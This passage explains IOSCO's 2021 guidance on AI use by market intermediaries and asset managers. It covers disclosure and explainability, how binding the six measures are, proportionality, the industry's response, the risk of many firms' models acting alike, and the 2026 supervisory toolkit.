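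IOSCO therefore wrote Measure 5 with little evidence of existing practice. It asked about disclosure again in a 2026 survey, which was open until 26 June, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Publication of IOSCO AI Supervisory Toolkit and Industry Practices Review survey* (2026).

### Disclosure and explainability

A firm can disclose a lot about a model that nobody can explain. The Financial Stability Board uses "transparency" to mean how far people receive appropriate information about a system, and "explainability" to mean how far they can understand how it turns inputs into outputs. For example, a firm that offers robo-advice could tell clients that it uses a neural network trained on five years of account data, but still be unable to explain why one client received a cautious portfolio.

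IOSCO treats transparency and explainability as a single risk area, but none of its six measures expressly requires a firm to explain individual results. The German regulator BaFin went further in a 2018 study that IOSCO summarises. It defined explainability as the ability to determine the main factors behind an individual decision, and said that supervisors would not accept a model presented as an unexplainable black box. *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, says that many existing guidelines on model risk only imply an explainability requirement, and that complex AI models would have difficulty meeting it.

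The CFA Institute (2025), an association of investment professionals, told IOSCO in a letter that the complexity and opacity of AI models ranked as the second biggest organisational risk in its own research, after data privacy. It also criticised IOSCO's 2025 report for concentrating on large language models, because the problem affects all deep learning.

After a model produces a result, firms can use methods that estimate which inputs influenced that result most. The Financial Stability Board warns that these methods have limits and advises against relying on only one. If a model remains hard to explain, the firm can restrict its use, test it more or have people examine its results more closely. If these steps do not reduce the risk enough, the firm should consider a more explainable model, even one that performs worse. The Board accepts that a less explainable model may be worth using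 to detect fraud, but expects more explanation for decisions that may greatly affect a customer, such as whether to grant a loan.

Disclosure is particularly difficult with large language models. IOSCO warned in 2025 that disclosures about investment products that use these models may be incomplete, inaccurate or hard to understand. Asking the model to explain its own advice would not solve this, because such models can give convincing but wrong answers.

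### What to tell a young client

IOSCO does not define "meaningful information". Suppose a 23-year-old has just joined the robo-adviser in the example. A statement that the firm "uses AI to improve its services" would be true but of no use to her. It would be more helpful to tell her that:

- a model predicts her attitude to risk, and the prediction affects which investments the firm recommends
- the model relies on past behaviour, and the firm has little information about hers
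- the model is wrong more often about clients with short histories
- she can correct her information and ask a person to review the result

The Financial Stability Board similarly says firms may tell customers when AI could materially influence a decision that affects them, what its limitations are, and what rights they have to an explanation or redress. A pension fund might want far more detail, including test results. The CFA Institute argues that regulators should treat professional and retail investors separately.

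The firm can warn the young client about short histories only if it has measured how accurate the model is for people like her. Even then, a warning would not make the recommendation suitable. If the model is wrong about 38% of younger clients, the firm should correct the model or give those clients a human adviser.

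## What force the guidance has and how it was received

### Non-binding and principles-based

IOSCO's guidance is non-binding, so nobody has a legal duty to follow it. It is also mostly principles-based, meaning it sets broad aims and leaves people free to choose how to meet them.

A binding rule can also be principles-based. In its annex on national approaches, IOSCO describes Rule 3110 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers. The rule requires a broker-dealer to have a supervisory system "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance with the law, but the firm chooses the design. By contrast, Luxembourg's 2018 paper on AI gives firms quite detailed practical advice but does not bind them.

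The six measures are mostly broad, with words such as "adequate" and "appropriate" that leave the regulator to decide how much testing or skill is enough. A few parts are more specific, such as those on the separate test environment and the service level agreement with suppliers.

IOSCO asks its members only to consider the measures carefully in the context of their own law, but it describes them as "expected standards of conduct" for firms. In March 2025 it used firmer language, writing that regulators should "continue to ensure" that firms' use of AI "abides by the guidance", which implies that regulators were already doing so.

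### "Should require" and "should consider requiring"

Under the guidance, regulators "should require" firms to follow Measures 2, 3 and 4, but only "should consider requiring" them to follow Measures 1, 5 and 6. Read literally, a regulator that considers Measure 6 and decides against any controls on data has still followed the guidance, while one that decides against requiring testing has departed from Measure 2. Neither would face a penalty, but the second would find its decision harder to defend if asked why its rules were weaker than IOSCO recommends.

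The choice of verb does not seem to reflect a measure's importance. Measure 1, on the accountability of senior managers, has the weaker verb, although the other controls depend on someone being responsible for them. IOSCO gives no reason for the difference, and the 2020 draft used the same verbs. Many regulators already had rules on both testing and the accountability of senior managers, so easier agreement where rules existed may not explain why testing has "should require" and Measure 1 does not.

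The explanations that follow the measures complicate matters further, because some are weaker than the measure and others are stronger:

| Measure | Wording of the measure | Wording of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accountability | Regulators should consider requiring | Regulators should consider requiring |
| 2. Testing | Regulators should require | Firms should |
| 3. Skills | Regulators should require | Regulators should consider requiring |
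| 4. Suppliers | Regulators should require | Firms should |
| 5. Disclosure | Regulators should consider requiring | Firms should |
| 6. Data | Regulators should consider requiring | Firms should |

It makes more sense to treat all six measures as recommendations of similar weight than to rank them by their verbs, because the verbs in the measures give one order and those in the explanations give another. *IOSCO publishes AI guidance for market intermediaries and asset managers* (2021), by the law firm Clifford Chance, likewise presents all six as measures for IOSCO members "to consider".

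### How proportionality works

IOSCO wants proportionality to guide how regulators and firms apply every measure. In the 2021 report, IOSCO tells them to consider:

- the activity
- how complex the activity is
- risk profiles
- how autonomous the AI is
- how the technology could affect client outcomes and market integrity

IOSCO added autonomy to the list after the 2020 draft and does not explain why. The addition has become more useful with the arrival of AI agents. The same language model needs much tighter controls if it can place trades than if it drafts a recommendation for a human adviser to review.

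IOSCO calls the size of the firm "only one factor", because a fairly small firm can have a large effect on a market. It also notes that tools clients use directly may affect them more than tools in the back office. Respondents to the consultation felt strongly that the activity matters more than the firm's size.

These factors can point in different directions. Suppose a large bank uses a complex model to sort internal documents, and a trading firm with five staff uses a simple algorithm that sends orders without human approval. The bank's model is more complex, but the trading firm's algorithm is more autonomous and can do more harm to the market. IOSCO does not say how to weigh the factors and leaves the decision to the regulator, although its remarks on size suggest that the small firm needs the stricter controls.

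IOSCO adds that proportionality should not undermine the "key safeguards" in the guidance. It doesn't identify these safeguards, so a firm and its regulator could disagree about which controls the firm may reduce.

### The industry's case for using existing rules

The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA) represents large financial firms through member associations in Europe, Asia and North America. GFMA (2020) argued in its response to the consultation that regulation should be technology-neutral, meaning it should concern outcomes, not the technique a firm uses. On this view, a client who receives unsuitable advice suffers the same harm whether the adviser used a neural network or a spreadsheet, so one suitability rule should cover both.

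GFMA added that existing law covered much of what firms do with AI, including their conduct, outsourcing and use of personal data. Many regulators also require model risk management, a set of controls on how firms build, test and use models. GFMA therefore wanted IOSCO to look for gaps first and fill only those, perhaps concentrating on uses that pose a high risk to clients. GFMA argued that where AI does not change the risk of an activity, extra requirements would overlap with existing ones and create inconsistencies.

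GFMA also complained that the draft assumed "as a base case" that no existing rules reduced the risks of AI. This was an exaggeration, because the chapter GFMA was criticising began with a passage on existing obligations, including those on governance, outsourcing and the testing of algorithms. But the passage was short and did not discuss model risk management.

IOSCO's feedback statement did not directly answer GFMA's argument about gaps. Both versions of the report said that few jurisdictions had rules specifically for AI and that firms should consider whether their existing processes were still enough. IOSCO's research gave some reason to doubt that they were, since many firms had no compliance staff who could challenge a machine learning algorithm. This finding suggests that firms needed more guidance on what existing rules meant for AI, but it does not quite refute GFMA's argument,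 because a firm without suitable staff may simply be failing to comply with those rules.

GFMA had more success with the wording. It proposed the terms "rights and remedies" and "unjustifiable bias", and IOSCO used nearly the same words in Measure 4 and in the explanation of Measure 6. IOSCO also accepted GFMA's points that real-time monitoring and kill switches do not suit every system, and that managers who already oversee technology could also oversee AI. Other respondents may have asked for the same changes.

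IOSCO rejected GFMA's request that regulators "permit firms to consider" how much to disclose. Measure 5 leaves that decision to regulators. GFMA also asked IOSCO to make proportionality a separate measure and to exclude algorithms that follow fixed rules. IOSCO kept proportionality as a general principle and adopted a broader definition of AI.

GFMA also objected that firms that securities regulators do not oversee can be active in capital markets without following the guidance. It considered this unfair to its members and a problem for supervisors, who cannot check how those firms govern their AI. The measures cover only firms that IOSCO's members regulate, so they do not address this problem.

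The industry's position has changed little since then. In April 2025 FIA, a trade association for the futures industry, again urged IOSCO to take a technology-neutral approach and focus on outcomes and use cases (FIA 2025).

When the consultation opened, Hazel Henderson, the editor of Ethical Markets, welcomed it but wanted IOSCO to go much further. She called for "full transparency", with all algorithms used in financial markets open to examination. IOSCO instead asked for meaningful disclosure and warned against too much of it.

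### How law firms read the report

Law firms told their clients to take the report seriously. Simmons & Simmons' *IOSCO guidance on artificial intelligence for financial services firms* (2021) describes the guidance as not binding on regulators but "indicative of the best practices" for firms.

In *Three Takeaways from the IOSCO Report to Securities Regulators on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Debevoise called the report's concepts "not new", but thought regulators were likely to use the report as a frame of reference, or even a benchmark, when developing their own approaches. GFMA had also regarded much of the subject as familiar, and concluded that existing rules might be enough. Debevoise instead took the report as an acknowledgement that they might not be, and that regulators might need new rules for AI.

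A non-binding report can become a benchmark without any change in the law. A supervisor judging whether a firm's controls are "adequate" needs something to compare them with, and may use IOSCO's six measures if her country has nothing more specific. The firm would still be answering for a breach of national law, but the guidance would have influenced how the supervisor applied that law.

Debevoise therefore recommended that firms train senior leaders and rehearse an AI failure, including who would decide to use the kill switch, how the business would continue and whom the firm would have to inform. It also reminded its clients that US disclosure rules already applied. Guidance issued by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2017 is more specific than anything in Measure 5. It said robo-advisers should tell their clients that an algorithm manages their accounts, describe the algorithm's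 assumptions and limits, and explain how far humans are involved.

Law firms sell advice on compliance, so they have some incentive to predict that regulators will pay close attention. Debevoise's prediction was plausible, but testing it would require evidence that regulators have used the measures.

### When many firms' models act alike

The six measures apply to each firm separately, but some of the dangers of AI arise only when many firms use similar systems. Suppose 20 fund managers each have a model that sells a certain bond if its price falls by 5%. Each manager tests the model in a simulated crisis and finds that it can sell $10 million of the bond without moving the price much. If the price then falls by 5%, all 20 models place sell orders at once, for a total of $200 million. That could push the price down much further, even though every firm had carried out the test in Measure 2.

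Several regulators had already raised concerns about firms trading in the same way, which IOSCO reports in its annex on national approaches. French regulators warned that algorithms built on similar variables could lead high-frequency traders to the same strategy, increasing volatility as they bought or sold together. Luxembourg's regulator worried about many institutions using the same trading algorithm, especially one with errors in it. China's entry recommends that regulators require intermediaries to monitor how concentrated their service providers are, partly to prevent trading strategies from converging.

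None of the six measures addresses the risk that many firms will rely on the same model. In Measure 2, IOSCO says tests should reflect the "systematic risks" of AI, but it doesn't explain the term, and a firm cannot test its model against competitors' models that it has never seen. The omission is understandable, because the Board had asked for guidance on the conduct of firms. It is still the most important limit of the measures, since a regulator could adopt all six and not know that half of its market relied on the same model.

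Later work has given regulators more reason to look at the market as a whole. In 2023 the Dutch regulator studied four firms that trade on their own account and found that a significant proportion of their trading algorithms relied on machine learning. According to IOSCO, the Dutch regulator identified risks including concentration and procyclical behaviour, meaning trading that reinforces a rise or fall in prices. In *Regulatory Considerations Regarding Accelerated Use of AI in Securities Markets*, a technical note published by the International Monetary Fund, Lim, Singh and Stobo (2025) warn that AI may concentrate systems and models among a few key players. They also list more uniform risk assessments as a threat to financial stability and call for close monitoring of the market.

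The remedy Luxembourg's regulator suggested in 2018 was to monitor potential effects on the whole system and issue warnings when necessary. A measure based on this would have to give the task to regulators, because only they can collect information from many competing firms.

### What regulators had done by 2025

For its March 2025 report, IOSCO surveyed the 33 members of its Fintech Task Force, which leads its work on financial technology, and some self-regulatory organisations. Twenty-four regulators from 24 jurisdictions and six self-regulatory organisations replied. The regulators that replied are a small part of IOSCO's membership and are probably more interested in technology than the rest.

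IOSCO found three broad approaches, which can overlap:

- Some regulators applied their existing rules to AI, often on the principle of technological neutrality.
- Others issued specific requirements for AI, or guidance on how existing rules apply to it.
- Some jurisdictions had or were considering separate laws or frameworks for AI.

IOSCO does not say how many regulators took each approach. It reports that all but one of 27 respondents had discussed AI with market participants, 15 had given firms oral or written guidance on AI, and six had offered a product trial, sample data or a testing environment. None had exempted firms from any requirements.

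Much of the guidance explains existing law, which is close to what GFMA had wanted. In May 2024 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) set out how the EU's investment rules apply to firms that use AI to serve retail clients. Canadian securities regulators published a similar notice on their own law that December and asked whether they should change their approach. American regulators have also used existing law, and the SEC has brought several cases over false statements about the use of AI.

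The EU's AI Act is the best-known separate law. According to IOSCO, it identifies two high-risk uses in finance: judging people's creditworthiness, and assessing risks and prices in life and health insurance. The list does not include robo-advice or algorithmic trading, which are both prominent in the 2021 report.

IOSCO also surveyed market participants through its affiliate members and received 184 responses. More than half came from Central or South America and another 15% from Africa, and smaller firms were over-represented. The results are weak evidence about large firms in Europe, North America or Asia.

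In a later report, IOSCO reprinted the six measures in an annex and concluded that the guidance "remains relevant today". But the report's chapter on members' responses gives no figure for how many regulators had adopted the measures, and does not trace any national rule or guidance to them.

Similar wording in other regulators' guidance would be weak evidence that the six measures influenced it. Singapore published its principles on AI in finance in 2018, and Hong Kong's banking regulator published its own in November 2019. Both address some of the same topics as the measures, but they came out before the 2020 draft. IOSCO also based the measures partly on what several regulators already expected of firms.

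The influence of the 2021 guidance on later documents is harder to judge. ESMA and regulators from India, Hong Kong, Singapore and Canada belonged to the working group behind the 2025 report, so they knew about the guidance. They may have drawn on it in their own documents, or reached similar conclusions from their own law and experience.

Some firms still had the problems that IOSCO described in 2021. Australia's securities regulator examined 624 uses of AI, current or in development, at 23 firms in banking, credit, insurance and financial advice. It found that the firms were mostly cautious, but some had gaps in how they assessed risks to consumers, and at some, governance lagged behind the use of AI.

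### The 2026 toolkit

The toolkit that IOSCO published in May 2026 is for supervisors to use in their daily work. IOSCO also issued the tools as a separate document that supervisors can take to inspections. According to the press release carried by Mondo Visione, the toolkit has three layers. The first sets out risk areas for supervisors to consider, the second provides tools for overseeing firms, and the third suggests indicators for monitoring how firms adopt and use AI. On *IA talks AI*, a podcast from the IA, the trade association of British investment managers, a speaker from IOSCO described the first layer as the themes that come up "day in, day out", such as governance, model risk and how firms tell investors about their use of AI.

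The tools in the second layer cover four areas:

- governance and risk management, which corresponds most closely to Measure 1
- outside suppliers and outsourcing, the subject of Measure 4
- disclosure, the subject of Measure 5
- recordkeeping and reporting, which in 2021 was mostly a matter of the audit trail under Measure 1

Testing, staff skills and data quality each had a measure in 2021 but have no separate area here. Recordkeeping is more prominent, which makes sense for a document about inspections, since inspectors can check little without records.

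IOSCO's *Supervisory Toolkit for AI Use in Capital Markets* (2026) has no more legal force than the 2021 report. It describes its tools as non-binding, non-prescriptive and not exhaustive, and A&O Shearman notes that they are meant to complement, not replace, national frameworks. The tools could still affect firms more directly than the six measures did, because a regulator usually has to write or interpret a rule before a measure affects a firm, while a supervisor with existing powers can use the toolkit at the next inspection.

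The toolkit also deals with newer risks because it extends to generative and agentic AI. Investment Executive's *IOSCO takes on growing AI risk* quotes a passage in which IOSCO lists hallucination (convincing but false statements produced by a model) and problems of "autonomy and control" among the risks that may emerge. IOSCO is also considering how its work should reflect the use of AI in cyber-attacks.

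The third layer could help with the danger of many firms using similar models. IOSCO suggests sector-wide surveys of firms' AI inventories, their dependence on outside suppliers and how concentrated those suppliers are. These surveys could show a regulator that many firms rely on the same model, which it could not learn from any single firm.

Few regulators seem ready to apply the guidance. IOSCO found that supervisors rarely used surveys, that only a few could monitor markets in real time, and that most respondents did not use AI in their own monitoring. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA) had told IOSCO in 2020 that regulators needed to develop their own skills and resources, but Measure 3 requires skills only of firms.

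Firms need not wait for their regulators to act, because the Financial Stability Board addresses its proposed practices of 2026 directly to them.
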